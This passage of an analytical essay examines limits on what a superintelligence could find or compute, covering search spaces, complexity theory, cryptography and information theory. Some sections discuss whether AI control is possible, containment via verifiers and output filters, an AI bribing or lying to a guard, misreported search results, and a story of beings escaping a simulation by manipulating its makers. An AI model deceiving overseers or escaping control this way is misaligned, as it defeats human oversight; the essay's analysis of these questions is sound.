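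Bostrom says we were lucky that this was the calculation that went wrong. The possibility of a mistake limits how low P(E) can go. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a calculation puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If one such calculation in a thousand has a serious flaw, and the disaster has a 1 per cent chance of being possible when it does, the flaw alone contributes

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001,

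or one in 100,000. This is 10,000 times the calculated risk, so further decimal places in the calculation are worth much less than a second team checking it.

### Why a vast search space can be empty

People often reason that with so many possible molecules, machines or pictures, one of them must do the job. But the expected number of hits is the number of candidates multiplied by the proportion of them that have the wanted property. If there are 10^100 candidates and the proportion is 10^-120, the expected number is

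10^100 × 10^-120 = 10^-20.

The chance of even one hit can't exceed this number, so the space is almost certainly empty.

Ordinary-looking requirements can reduce the proportion of candidates that qualify to 10^-120. Suppose the artefact has to meet 400 independent conditions, each of which half of all candidates meet. The proportion that meet all of them is 1 in 2^400, or about 10^-120. A file of 332 bits has roughly 10^100 possible forms, so we shouldn't expect any of them to qualify. Longer files would add candidates, but each extra such condition cancels the gain from one extra bit.

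A large expected number of hits doesn't prove that any exist either. Suppose we are 99 per cent sure that the proportion of hits is zero, and think there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 10^-50. With 10^100 candidates, the expected number of hits is 10^48, all of it from the unlikely case, but the chance that even one exists is still only 1 per cent.

To use the formula, we need to know the proportion, and we can't determine by random testing whether it is very small or zero. If a billion random candidates all fail, we can be fairly confident that the proportion is below about 3 in a billion. In a space of 10^100 candidates, that limit is consistent with 10^91 hits and also with none. We can do better only if we understand why a candidate would have the property. For example, a chemist may know the shape of the protein a drug must fit.

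### What a failed search teaches

A search that finds nothing is evidence that the artefact doesn't exist, but how strong the evidence is depends on how likely the search was to find it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let p be the probability we gave to existence beforehand, and let s be the probability that the search would have succeeded if the artefact existed. After a failure, the probability of existence is

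p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

The numerator is the probability that the artefact exists and the search missed it. The denominator is the probability that the search fails for any reason, including that there was nothing to find. If p is 50 per cent and s is 80 per cent, the probability that the artefact exists after a failed search is 0.1 / 0.6, or about 17 per cent.

| Chance the search would have found it | Probability it exists after failure |
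|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 49.99998% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 99% | 1% |

The first row describes a search that covered a negligible share of the space, with nothing to indicate where a solution was more likely to be. We learn almost nothing from such a search, however long it took or however much it cost. The mathematicians who stopped looking for another way to write 3 as a sum of three cubes had overestimated s.

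Repeating a search helps only if the second attempt could find what the first one missed. If a solution has a 50 per cent chance of existing, and a search has an 80 per cent chance of finding it if it does, one failed search lowers the probability that it exists to about 17 per cent. A second, independent failure lowers it to about 4 per cent. If the second search would miss whatever the first one missed, the probability stays at about 17 per cent.

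The more someone trusts a superintelligence to find whatever exists, the more its failure to find something should persuade them that there was nothing to find. Somebody might give a strong cognitive hazard a 1 in 100 chance of existing, and think a superintelligence would have a 99 per cent chance of finding one if it exists. If the superintelligence looked hard and found nothing, that person should lower the first figure to about 1 in 10,000. We would have to know that it really looked and that it reported the result truthfully, which might be difficult. Human failures to find such an image are much weaker evidence, since hardly anybody has looked for one systematically.

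### Substitutes

Most goals can be reached in more than one way, so when a particular solution doesn't exist, a substitute will often do. No program can shorten every file without losing information, but a photographer who wants to fit more pictures on a disk can use one that discards detail viewers won't notice.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) uses pinball as an example. Tiny differences in the ball's motion grow with each bounce. After more than a few bounces, no intelligence can predict where the ball will go, so nobody can make a perfect long-range plan for a game. A machine could still beat a human by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most unpredictable parts of the table. Similarly, nobody can forecast the weather in detail more than about ten days ahead. People can influence it a little by seeding clouds, but to control it they would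 have to adjust their actions every day as the forecast errors grew.

A substitute can get around an obstacle that blocks one means and leaves others open, but not one that blocks the outcome itself. For example, no method can store every possible 100-bit file exactly in fewer than 100 bits, and approximate copies don't meet the requirement. Similarly, no vehicle can carry help to a planet ten light years away by tomorrow, because nothing can travel faster than light. A substitute that would eventually work can also fail because it takes too long or costs too much.

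An AI that wants a guard to open a door has many alternatives to an image that seizes control of the guard's mind. It might offer money, tell a convincing lie or wait for a careless guard. Proof that no such image exists would reassure people who fear seeing one, but it shouldn't persuade anybody to leave the door to a single guard.

### Whether control of a superintelligence is possible

People are searching for a reliable way to control a superintelligence, but that might not exist either. In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) complains that researchers assume there is one without having shown it. He thinks they should first check that the problem isn't unsolvable, as computer scientists normally do before putting resources into a problem. He concludes that we can make AI safer but never completely safe, which he considers insufficient when human survival is at stake.

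He also quotes Yudkowsky's warning against giving up too early. The claim that safe superintelligence is impossible covers every design anyone could ever think of, so one working design would refute it. Proving impossibility therefore requires an argument as general as the one about compressors.

Rudnick (2019), in *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, tries to prove from definitions that humans cannot control a superintelligence. He defines a superintelligence as more intelligent than every human, and controlling it as limiting what it can do. He claims that anyone who limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who controlled one would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than every human, which is a contradiction.

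The whole argument depends on the claim that less intelligent beings cannot limit a superintelligence. As Rudnick admits, the same isn't true of minds in general, because a parasitic fungus can make an ant climb a plant and bite a leaf. He therefore restricts the claim to superintelligences, and defends it by comparing control to a game of chess against a program that no human can beat. But if people gave a machine its goals while it was no smarter than they were, it might act to preserve those goals as it improved, much as Gandhi would have refused to press a button that made him willing to kill. Rudnick replies that this would be control only in an insignificant sense. Even so, less intelligent beings would be limiting what a superintelligence does, so the claim is not true by definition.

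Computer science provides a more serious argument. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) argues that even if we could write down a perfect set of rules for keeping people from harm, we couldn't guarantee containment. The argument relies on Alan Turing's proof that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

If a checker could always tell correctly whether an AI program is safe, somebody could write a program that includes a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. The program would then do something harmful if the answer was "safe" and behave harmlessly if it was "unsafe". The checker would be wrong either way, so no checker can work on every program.

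*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts this result but denies that it makes safe AI impossible. We can choose which programs to build, so we don't need a test that works on every possible program, just as a bridge engineer doesn't need one that works on every possible steel structure. The paper proposes starting with a few components that we can prove safe and combining them only in ways that provably keep the result safe. This gives an infinite family of provably safe programs, even though many other programs remain impossible to classify.

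One such design puts a filter after a model that always finishes its computation. The filter tests each output against a formal statement of what we want, and replaces anything unacceptable with a harmless default. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the statement is hard to write, and that the defaults could make the system less useful. The guarantee can fail when the model runs in a loop, as it does in AI agents, because the whole system might never stop and the filter can't test an output that never arrives. The researchers therefore propose forcing the system to stop after a limited number of steps. They add that this makes it possible in principle to check whether the system is safe, but doesn't make it safe.

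This reply defeats the supposed proof of impossibility. It doesn't show that any of the provably safe programs would be a superintelligence worth having, so whether a control method exists remains an open question, like whether Bostrom's urn contains a black ball.

Whether an alignment method exists also depends on how good it has to be. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that disaster doesn't necessarily follow if we can't align AI perfectly. People's values differ, and a future run by somebody else's values needn't be a catastrophe. An AI whose values were about as close to ours as other people's are might therefore be acceptable, though Grace says nobody knows how close is close enough. Relaxing the requirement can only increase the proportion of designs that meet it, so a perfect method might not exist even if there are many adequate ones.

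## Solutions that exist but take too long to compute

Some string of symbols would probably run as a program far more intelligent than any human. The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt (2015) accepted this but doubted that anybody would find such a program. His essay, *Monstret i Turings bibliotek* ("The Monster in the Library of Turing"), reviews *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of such programs. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2015) replied on his blog in *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing*. He agreed that the program exists but thought the search much less hopeless. Both therefore accept condition E, existence, but disagree about condition C, that the available computation is enough.

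### Three libraries

The Library of Babel comes from a 1941 story by Jorge Luis Borges. Each book has 410 pages of 40 lines, with 80 characters to a line, for a total of 1,312,000 characters. The library holds every possible book that can be written with 25 symbols, so it has 25^1,312,000 books, a number with about 1.8 million digits. One of the books contains *Hamlet*, and more than 31 million others differ from it by a single character. Nearly all the rest are gibberish.

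Putting the books in alphabetical order doesn't make them much easier to find. Häggström imagines 25 buildings, one for each possible first letter, each with 25 floors for the second letter, and so on. To find a book, we would need to know every letter in it. In this sense, anyone with a keyboard already has the whole library, since typing a book's letters in order is the same as fetching it.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett adapted the idea in 1995 as the Library of Mendel, which holds every DNA sequence up to some length. Häggström sets that length at ten billion letters. The sequences that would produce a living organism far outnumber the particles in the observable universe, yet they make up an extremely small proportion of the library. Dennett calls them "Vast but Vanishing."

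Husfeldt's own addition, the Library of Turing, holds every possible computer program. One volume prints "Hello, world!" Another is Eliza, a 1966 program that imitates conversation by rearranging the user's sentences. If a computer can reproduce whatever a brain does, some volume answers questions exactly as Einstein would have. Husfeldt thinks it would be smug to suppose that evolution has already produced the best problem solver that logic allows, so the library presumably holds a better one, which he calls the monster.

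### The trouble with trying everything

People outside computer science may believe what Husfeldt calls a fallacy, that the rest is easy because computers are good at repetitive work and must reach the right volume eventually. In Lisp, an early language for AI, the program that prints "Hello, world!" is one of the simplest anyone writes. It is 23 characters long, and each character can be any of 128. Husfeldt imagines a computer that has tried a billion strings a second since the Big Bang. It would not yet have finished the 128^13 (about 2.5 × 10^27) strings of 13 characters. A million such computers would get less than three characters further. Trying all the strings of 23 characters in the same time would take about 7 × 10^21 computers.

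How much a bigger computer helps depends on how fast the work grows with the size of the problem, n. The table compares a budget of 10^15 steps with one a million times larger. (The expression n! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n.)

| Steps needed for size n | Largest n with 10^15 steps | Largest n with 10^21 steps |
|---|---|---|
| n | 10^15 | 10^21 |
| n² | about 32 million | about 32 billion |
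| 2ⁿ | 49 | 69 |
| n! | 17 | 21 |

Husfeldt and Häggström also argued about where simulating a brain belongs in such a table. Bostrom had written that once technicians could automatically emulate small pieces of brain tissue, the rest would be a matter of scaling up. Husfeldt replied that scaling up was the whole problem. Häggström saw no reason why the computation should grow exponentially with the number of neurons, n. Husfeldt explained in the comments that he hadn't meant to claim it would, because n² would be bad enough. With a billion neurons and 100 updates a second, n² operations per update would require 100 billion ordinary computers.

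Another commenter pointed out that each neuron has only about 1,000 connections, which reduces the requirement to 100,000 computers. The brain has closer to 100 billion neurons, so this estimate should be a hundred times larger and Husfeldt's ten thousand times larger. All these figures depend on the assumption that one operation can stand in for one connection, which nobody knows to be true.

### Häggström's reply

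Häggström says Husfeldt would have won the argument if the Library of Turing had no structure, because nothing could then improve on exhaustive search. But without structure, programmers couldn't write useful programs either. They do this by building on parts that already work and testing as they go.

Häggström compares the mistake to one made by William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, who tried to prove Darwinian evolution impossible by tacitly assuming that the Library of Mendel has no structure. It does have structure, because working organisms tend to resemble other working organisms. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges gives the example of the proteins that let us see red and green, which are about 96 per cent alike. Chance would be extremely unlikely to produce either from scratch, but changing one into the other is fairly easy.

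Husfeldt avoids Dembski's mistake by accepting that nature must have followed some gradient, a series of small improvements, to arrive at the human brain. He objects that we don't know how to recognise the gradient or follow it efficiently. Häggström answers that we could copy nature's method and also use our own intelligence to make larger jumps. The brain's existence is good evidence that blind trial and error can reach human intelligence, but weaker evidence about anything beyond that.

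Husfeldt thought *machine learning*, in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples instead of following rules that people have written, was an especially unlikely route to superintelligence. That doubt now looks mistaken. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found that the computation used to train machine-learning systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. In late 2015, the year of Husfeldt's essay, firms began to train models that needed 10 to 100 times more computation. Ngo (2023), in *Visualizing the deep learning revolution*, attributes the dramatic progress of the past decade mainly to scaling up simple algorithms, with little help from deeper theory. Machine learning now produces systems that write software and converse on almost any subject, which the older, rule-based approach never did.

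A large neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, and training sets them by following a gradient. Each training step measures the network's error on some examples, then uses calculus to work out, for all the numbers at once, whether raising each one slightly would increase or decrease the error. It then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the process repeats. Training examines a negligible share of the possible settings and still arrives at a useful program.

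Nobody has shown that this gradient leads all the way to superintelligence, so Husfeldt could still be right about the monster. But he admitted in 2015 that he was betting the future of civilisation on the difficulty of a problem he couldn't define, and he thought it might be wise to take Bostrom's worry seriously anyway. Häggström thought superintelligence had a good chance of arriving this century, perhaps much sooner. His essay *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026) first appeared under a Swedish title meaning that AI development must be curbed as soon as possible.

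### Searching without structure

Cryptographers design search problems with no usable structure. A cipher scrambles a message with a secret key, often a string of 256 zeros and ones, which allows 2^256 possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10^77. With a good cipher, a key with one wrong digit produces the same sort of gibberish as a key that is wrong throughout, so an attacker can't tell when a guess is close. If each of N keys is equally likely to be the right one, trying them one by one takes (N + 1)/2 attempts on average in any order, so greater intelligence doesn't help an attacker choose a better order.

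Physics puts a price on those attempts. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least

kT ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At 3 kelvin, slightly warmer than empty space, this comes to about 2.87 × 10^-23 joules. If trying a key means erasing at least one bit, trying them all costs

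1.16 × 10^77 × 2.87 × 10^-23 ≈ 3.3 × 10^54 joules.

The Sun will radiate about 1.2 × 10^44 joules over ten billion years. The search would therefore use the lifetime output of roughly 28 billion Suns, or half that if it found the key halfway through, as it would on average.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2009) calculates in *The Doghouse* that a typical supernova, excluding its neutrinos, releases enough energy to run a counter through every 219-bit number. Each further bit doubles the energy needed. He concludes that nobody will search 256-bit keys by brute force until computers are "built from something other than matter and occupy something other than space."

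Goldberg (2001), in *septillion operations per second*, had already objected to an earlier version of this argument. Landauer's bound applies to erasing information, and a *reversible* computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle use less energy. The objection is correct, so the figure of 28 billion Suns applies only to computers that erase information as they run. But a reversible computer would still have to try the keys, and a billion machines trying 10^18 keys a second each would need nearly 4 × 10^42 years.

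None of this makes messages safe. Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on what the theory of computation implies for AI, lists methods the US National Security Agency has used, including implanting hardware in computers on their way to customers, tapping cables and stealing keys.

Someone who insists on a picture that seizes the mind can't use a substitute in this way, and there are vastly more small greyscale pictures than keys. An optimiser could find a picture that works only if some pictures came closer to working than others and it could measure the difference, or if it understood the brain well enough to design one directly.

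Quantum computers can search faster, but not by enough to change this. A quantum computer can process a combination of all N candidates at once, but reading the result gives only one of them. The chance of reading a particular candidate is the square of a quantity called its amplitude. At first every candidate has amplitude 1/√N, so the chance of reading the right one is 1/N. In 1996 Lov Grover found a method that raises the right candidate's amplitude by roughly 2/√N at each step. After t steps the chance of success is about 4t²/N, as long as that is small, and it gets close to 1 after on the order of √N steps. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that any quantum method for unstructured search needs at least on the order of √N steps.

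A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm needs roughly the square root of the number of candidates in steps, so it can search a million candidates in about a thousand steps. Searching 2^256 keys would take about 2^128 steps, or 3.4 × 10^38, which is about 10^22 years at a billion steps a second. Splitting the keys among a billion quantum computers would make the search only about 30,000 times faster, because each computer's search time is proportional to the square root of the number of keys it searches.

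### P versus NP

Most practical problems have some structure, but finding enough of it is hard. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities and return home can choose from about 6 × 10^16 round trips. A method from the 1960s finds the shortest by working out the best way to cover each small group of cities and combining these into larger ones. It takes about n² × 2ⁿ steps, or 420 million for 20 cities, which is over 100 million times fewer than listing every trip. But for 100 cities it would take about 10^34 steps.

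Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as n² or n³. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can solve. The class NP contains those for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. "Is there a round trip shorter than 5,000 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone given such a trip can add up the distances. Everything in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, which would mean that whenever we can check a solution efficiently, we can also find one efficiently.

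Most experts think P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. The travelling salesman problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give us one for every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no efficient algorithm solves every case of the salesman problem exactly, and *10 quick takes about AGI* points out that this holds even for a superintelligence. Husfeldt relies on this when he says that a generation of serious research has found nothing better than exhaustive search for many innocent-looking problems. Häggström also expects P and NP to differ, but doesn't see why this should stop anyone from finding a superintelligent program.

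He has a good case, because NP-hardness concerns exact answers to the worst cases. The cases people meet are often much easier, and a nearly perfect answer is usually good enough. Gwern reports that people have solved travelling salesman problems of up to 85,900 cities exactly. For a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world, people had found a route within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible by 2007. Gwern also lists training a deep neural network as NP-hard. Firms do this all the time, because they need a network that works well rather than the best one possible.

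The size of the problem matters too. An algorithm that takes n^10 steps counts as efficient and one that takes 2^(n/10) steps doesn't, but when n is 100, the first needs 10^20 steps and the second needs 1,024. Even when two agents face the same growth in difficulty, one may have much faster hardware or better-written programs. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every NP problem efficiently, since they would need only better rules of thumb than the ones evolution gave us.

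The writer Ramez Naam draws the opposite lesson from chemistry. Computing power per dollar has risen trillions of times since the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still hard because the computation required rises so steeply with their size. Gwern answers that chemists get by with approximations, though Naam says the fastest methods are also the least accurate.

Finding an approximate solution can also be NP-hard. Suppose each condition on a list involves three different yes-or-no choices and fails for exactly one of their eight possible combinations. Choosing at random meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Johan Håstad proved that, unless P equals NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee noticeably better results on every list, even when all the conditions can be met. Ciphers are another exception, because a good one is hard to break with almost any key.

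*10 quick takes about AGI* therefore goes too far when it says that we learn nothing practical about the limits of AI from complexity theory. A comment on LessWrong's copy of *Complexity no bar to AI* takes a more moderate view, calling complexity a decent guide to difficulty, particularly if we look at typical cases and approximate answers. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, recommends computational complexity as a firmer basis than "intelligence" for thinking about what AI can do. That is reasonable for precisely defined problems, but nobody has stated "take over the world" or "seize control of this viewer's mind" in a form that has a complexity class.

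### No free lunch

David Wolpert and William Macready proved in 1997 that no search algorithm is better than any other when we average over all possible problems. They called this a "no free lunch" theorem. Here a problem is a function f that gives each candidate a score. Let a₁ and a₂ be two algorithms that never test the same candidate twice, and let d be any list of scores that they might see in their first m tests. Then

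Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where each sum runs over every possible function f. An algorithm that moves towards higher scores does no better on this average than one that moves towards lower scores.

We can check a small case by hand. Suppose there are three candidates, A, B and C, and each scores 0 or 1, so there are eight possible functions. One searcher looks at A, then B, then C, and another looks at C, then B, then A. The table gives the number of looks each needs to find a 1.

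| Scores of A, B, C | Starting with A | Starting with C |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | never | never |
| 0, 0, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each searcher succeeds on the first look in four cases, on the second in two and on the third in one. Choosing the second candidate after seeing the first score doesn't help. Of the four functions that give A a score of 0, two give B a 1 and two give C a 1, so failing at A doesn't show whether to try B or C next.

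Now suppose we learn that the scores never fall as we go from A to C. This leaves only 0, 0, 0; 0, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; and 1, 1, 1. The searcher who starts with C finds a 1 on the first look whenever there is one, while the searcher who starts with A needs two looks on average. This knowledge has made one method better. If we had instead learned only that exactly one candidate scores 1, like someone trying to guess a cipher key, both searchers would need two looks on average.

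The theorem gives every function equal weight, and almost all functions are patternless. If each of a million candidates scores either 0 or 1, there are 2^1,000,000 possible functions. By the same counting as for compressed files, fewer than 1 in 2^998,999 of them have a program of 1,000 bits or less that calculates the scores. Real problems come from a world with regular laws and are seldom patternless. Gyges argues that the theorem would matter in practice only if we drew our problems at random from all possible ones, and that people's problems tend to resemble each other.

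But a short description doesn't guarantee an easy search. A cipher is a short program that runs quickly, yet its designers design it so that wrong keys give no useful hints. The argument against search based on the uniform average is a bad one, but rejecting it doesn't show that any particular search will succeed.

A claimed proof about AI runs into the same difficulty. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) considers a machine that is given samples of situations and how people behave in them, and must find a program that predicts the behaviour better than chance. The paper claims to prove that this is intractable, and its abstract concludes that any AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys" for human cognition.

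Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that the proof allows the samples to follow any pattern that a computer could generate efficiently. It establishes that every learning method fails on some such pattern, but not that human behaviour is one of the patterns that cause failure. The same reasoning would imply that no machine could learn to tell pictures darker than mid-grey from lighter ones, which is an easy task.

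Guerzhoy adds that every real learning system has an *inductive bias*, a built-in tendency to find some kinds of pattern more readily than others. Networks designed for images, for example, look for the same small features everywhere in a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for random dots. He says he hasn't proved human-like AI possible, and nobody knows whether an inductive bias good enough for it exists. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) takes the view that intelligence needs to handle only predictable data for which the resources needed for learning grow slowly, typically no faster than in proportion to the amount of data.

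### Unlimited time

An optimiser with unlimited time and memory can list every candidate that has a finite description, starting with the shortest, and run the verifier on each in turn. If the verifier always finishes and the artefact exists, the optimiser will eventually find it. In this case, intelligence affects only the speed of the search.

A search through an endless list never ends if the artefact doesn't exist. In 1900 the mathematician David Hilbert asked for a procedure to determine whether any given polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients has a solution in whole numbers. This was the tenth of his famous list of problems. A simple program can try all combinations of whole numbers between −1 and 1, then between −2 and 2, and so on, and stop when it finds a solution. Hilbert wanted a procedure that would also stop when there is none.

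No such procedure exists. Turing and Alonzo Church discovered in 1936 that some problems are unsolvable. Cooper (2012), in *The Incomputable Alan Turing*, describes this discovery as a challenge to three centuries of belief in a predictable world. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof, begun by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson, that any computer program can be turned into an equation that has a solution if and only if the program eventually stops. With Hilbert's procedure, we could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which Turing proved is impossible.

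For any length n, we can write only finitely many equations with n symbols. S(n) is the farthest we would have to search to solve any of those that have solutions. If an optimiser searches that far without solving an equation of length n, it can safely give up, because the equation has no solution. But if a computer could calculate S(n), or any number that was always at least as large, we would have Hilbert's procedure. So no computable function is at least as large as S(n) for every n, and the optimiser has no general method for knowing when it has searched far enough.

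The optimiser may still be able to prove that a particular equation has no solution, as with the proof that 32 is not a sum of three cubes, but such a proof isn't guaranteed to exist. For any consistent set of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some equation has no solution, but the axioms can't prove that it has none. The optimiser could add an axiom that settles the matter, but it would need some reason to believe the axiom was true.

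Even with unlimited time, an optimiser may not be able to recognise an artefact that exists. Suppose the goal is a program that never gets stuck, whatever input it receives. As with safety, no verifier can correctly judge whether every program has this property. The optimiser could search for programs together with proofs that they work, but it would miss any good program that has no proof.

None of this affects the small greyscale picture, because there are finitely many such pictures. An optimiser with unlimited time and a reliable verifier would either find one that seizes control of a viewer or establish that there are none. Texts can be any length, but only finitely many are short enough for a person to finish in a lifetime.

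## Solutions that cannot be identified from the available information

An optimiser with unlimited time could list every message that somebody might have sent, including the one they did send, and still lack the information to identify that one. This is a failure of condition I, information, and more computation doesn't fix it.

### The one-time pad

The one-time pad, a cipher dating from 1917, is the clearest example. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of letters as long as the message. They number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25. The sender adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, and subtracts 26 if the total is more than 25. With the key OLE, the message CAT becomes QLX. The receiver subtracts the key and gets CAT back.

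Someone who intercepts the ciphertext QLX can easily try all 26³ = 17,576 three-letter keys. The key OLE gives CAT, but NXR gives DOG, and every other three-letter string also appears exactly once, because exactly one key turns it into QLX. The interceptor ends up with a list of all three-letter strings, which they could have written without the ciphertext.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set out the mathematics of such ciphers in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined perfect secrecy by a condition that appears in Virtual Labs' *Vernam Cipher and Perfect secrecy* as

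P(M = m | C = c) = P(M = m)

for every message m and every coded text c. The pad meets this condition because all keys are equally likely, so every message had the same 1 in 17,576 chance of producing QLX. By Bayes' rule, seeing QLX then leaves all the probabilities where they were. An interceptor who gave YES a 30 per cent chance beforehand should still give it 30 per cent. They have learned only that somebody sent three letters.

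When a cipher uses one 256-bit key for a long English message, the coded text eventually contains enough information to identify the key. A random letter carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits of information, but English is so predictable that its letters carry only about 1.5. Each coded letter therefore gives an attacker about 3.2 bits of evidence about the key, and after about 80 letters only one plausible key remains. *Shannon's Theory of Secrecy Systems*, a textbook chapter, calls this length the unicity distance. Finding the key by brute force would take the energy of billions of Suns, but an attacker with unlimited computation could do it and read the message. With a one-time pad, each letter adds 4.7 bits of unknown key but only 3.2 bits of evidence, so there is never enough evidence to identify the key, however long the message.

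The guarantee fails if the sender uses a key twice. Subtracting one coded message from the other then cancels the key and leaves the difference between two pieces of English, which a patient codebreaker can often separate. American codebreakers read some Soviet telegrams of the 1940s because the people who made the pads had duplicated some pages. Without that mistake, even very clever codebreakers could not have worked out what the telegrams said.

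### The data-processing inequality

The pad is an extreme case of a general theorem. Information theory measures uncertainty about an unknown W by its *entropy*, H(W), in bits. If a lock has 10,000 equally likely codes, the entropy is log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits. The *mutual information* between W and some data X is the average amount by which learning X reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W | X).

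Learning the first digit of the code, for example, gives us about 3.3 bits and leaves 10.

Now let Y be anything that somebody computes from X, by any method and with any amount of effort. The data-processing inequality, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, state it, is

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

Processing data can't make it more informative about what we want to know. Anyone who has X could compute Y, so Y can't contain any information about W that X lacks. For someone who intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad, I(X; W) is zero, so I(Y; W) is zero too.

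X has to include everything the optimiser knows. For example, a coded text and its key can each reveal nothing about the message separately, but reveal all of it together. A clue that seems useless to a person may therefore be useful to an optimiser that has a million other clues to combine it with.

### Learning with closed eyes

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who writes about AI alignment, rejects the conclusion that thinking is pointless, which the inequality may seem to imply. In a forum thread on whether an AI's goals would stay the same as it learned, he grants that, for practical purposes, nobody can know what is in a cupboard without looking. But he says we can gain information by sitting with our eyes closed, except in a mathematical sense of "information". We can work out the logical consequences of what we know, and we can learn something about other people's minds by noticing how our own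 work.

Benson-Tilsen adds that even limits that hold in practice can matter less than we expected. For example, if both ends of a slow wire have the same image-generating AI, a short description may be enough to produce something very like a photograph that would normally need too many bits to send. This doesn't break any law of probability, because most of the detail was already in the AI at the receiving end. He thinks there are probably firm constraints on minds, but that we don't understand them well enough to use them.

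Finzi and colleagues discuss the same puzzle using AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human without studying human games. It started with only the rules and a short learning procedure, yet what it learned takes up megabytes. The classical theory implies that it gained almost no information, since the rules already determine which moves are good. Finzi and colleagues point out that this theory assumes an observer with unlimited computation. An observer with limited computation can know the rules of chess without knowing how to play it well.

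An experiment with *cellular automata* demonstrates this. These are rows of cells that switch on or off according to a fixed rule, which depends only on each cell's current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the last row from the first. The models learned rule 15 almost at once. They made no progress on rule 30, whose results they could not distinguish from random. On rule 54, their predictions kept improving with more computation. In all three cases the first row completely determined the last, so an observer with unlimited computation could have predicted it perfectly.

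Benson-Tilsen is therefore right about the everyday version of the limit, but his examples concern condition C, computation. We can separate the two conditions by asking whether somebody with unlimited time could work out the answer from what they already know. They could solve a chess position this way, but they often couldn't work out what is in a cupboard, and they could never work out a message encrypted with a one-time pad.

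### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* is about how much an ideal reasoner could learn from very little data. It is set in a world where the average IQ is 140 on our scale. Stars begin to brighten or dim, one each second, and over a month and a half the flashes encode 4,194,304 bits, about half a megabyte. Within hours people notice that the pattern roughly repeats every 16,384 bits, and they start to see it as a grid. After years of work two theories remain. In one, the grid is a view of objects in five-dimensional space, and in the other it is a cellular automaton.

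Ten years later a second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits discredit the leading automaton theories. The grids are frames of a film from another universe, and after a few more frames people have a good theory of its physics. They conclude that they are living in a simulation run by slow and rather unintelligent aliens. They study the aliens' psychology, persuade them to give them access to their internet, and trick someone into mixing chemicals that assemble into tiny machines. This takes people half a billion years, which is three days for the aliens.

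Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He says a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. He accepts there is a limit, since one more bit can't be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, but says people assume the limit must be close to what they are used to. Half a megabyte could in principle distinguish 2^4,194,304 possibilities, far more than anybody has ever needed to consider.

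The blogger titotal discussed the claim about the apple in 2023, which started a long argument. The claim's defenders said that a program for the laws of physics might fit in a kilobyte, while a few pictures provide megabytes of data. Its critics said that many other theories would fit the same pictures. Someone who has never heard of playing cards can't tell that a short run of numbers came from a deck. The reasoner would also have to work out that it was looking through a camera at a fruit on a planet, which takes much longer to describe than the law of gravity.

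Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner uses *Solomonoff induction*, which gives every possible program a starting probability that halves with each extra bit of length. If general relativity needs a program 100 bits longer than Newton's theory, it starts out about 10^30 times less probable. The two theories' predictions for the apple's fall differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. Both therefore give the frames the same probability, so the frames don't make relativity any more probable relative to Newton's theory. Yudkowsky allows for this when he says relativity might not be the dominant hypothesis.

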